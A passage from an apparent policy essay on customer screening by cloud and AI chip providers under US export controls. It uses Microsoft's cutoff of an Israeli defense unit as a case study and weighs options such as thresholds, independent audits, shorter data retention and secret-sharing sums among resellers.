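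On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages between employees, but not the customer's content. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

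The records were therefore enough to justify cutting off some services, but Microsoft hadn't discovered the problem from them. A review the company described in May 2025 had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. By August, journalists with sources inside the unit had told Microsoft which customer, country and kind of data to look for. Smith acknowledged that the reporting drew on sources Microsoft couldn't reach because of its privacy commitments to customers.

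Microsoft also knew who its customer was, which cloud companies often don't in export control cases. The hard part was finding out what the ministry was storing. In a typical diversion case, the provider can easily count a tenant's chips but doesn't know who is behind the tenant. Bills, support requests and employees' messages could help identify them too. For example, an engineer may have received a question from someone at a Shenzhen company that isn't named in the contract. But the provider would need a reason to search for that message among millions of others.

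The case also shows the limits of cutting off a customer. The Guardian reported, citing unnamed sources, that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands in early August, weeks before Microsoft acted. Rights groups thought the company had done too little. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) describes a joint letter asking Microsoft to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by Israeli military and government bodies. A cloud company that never reads its customers' content will find it hard to tell which of its remaining services contribute to such abuses.

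### Ways to collect less

Exempting small users is the simplest way to reduce both cost and intrusion, and the November rule already does this with its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. But a fixed threshold covers fewer chips as they become more powerful. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that some members' products had become nearly four times as powerful in two years. The threshold equals 300 GB200 chips today, but would equal only 75 chips four times as powerful. BIS would have to raise it regularly to keep exempting the same customers, though it might decide that small users of such powerful chips also need screening.

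Exempting small providers is riskier. The Commerce Department rejected the idea in its 2024 proposal because attackers could use the exempt companies. The same would happen with chips, since a front company would look for the operator that asks the fewest questions. Giving small operators free screening software and a standard questionnaire would reduce their costs while still requiring them to screen customers.

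Independent verifiers can check sensitive records and pass on only the conclusion. The January rule uses independent laboratories to test chips, and BIS accepts certified auditors for site visits. But there is no public evidence that any chip seller regularly has auditors check operators' tenant lists. Such audits would add a fee, and the operator shouldn't be free to replace an auditor who asks hard questions.

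Cloud companies could also share some of the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes a "consortium" approach, in which providers would join a program to deter abuse and might then be exempt from identifying each foreign customer. Commerce included such an exemption in its proposal, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted as of March 2025.

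Keeping customers' identity records for less time would cost companies very little. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted companies to destroy identity documents promptly after confirming that a customer was American. The 2024 proposal required only a description of each document, not a copy, but the group expected many companies to keep copies in case of an audit. A rule could prevent this by stating that a note of the document type, the date and the result is sufficient proof. For exports, the five-year record-keeping requirement limits how much a company can delete. Customers of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service can already change how long it keeps their telemetry.

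Firms could go further and use cryptography to show whether their total is above the limit without revealing their individual figures. For example, three resellers might rent H100s in the same data center, each with some Chinese-owned customers and a figure it wants to keep from the others. Each splits its figure into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other resellers. Each then adds up the pieces it holds and publishes the sum.

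| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | True number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller A | 410 | −250 | 140 | 300 |
| Reseller B | −90 | 500 | −130 | 280 |
| Reseller C | 75 | 60 | 65 | 200 |
| Published sum | 395 | 310 | 75 | 780 |

The three published sums total 780 chips, more than the 757 that fit under the threshold. Nobody has learned another reseller's number. A real system would use much larger random numbers, so that a single piece reveals nothing. More steps could also hide the total and reveal only whether it exceeds 757. Researchers in Boston have used this kind of calculation to study pay gaps without seeing any employer's payroll.

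No chip or cloud vendor is publicly known to use such a proof for export controls. The proof reliably checks the arithmetic, but not whether the reported numbers are true. If reseller C reports 150 chips instead of 200, the total falls to 730 and the data center appears to comply. An auditor would still have to check each reseller's figures against its contracts and the number of chips installed, and find out who owns the reseller's customers.
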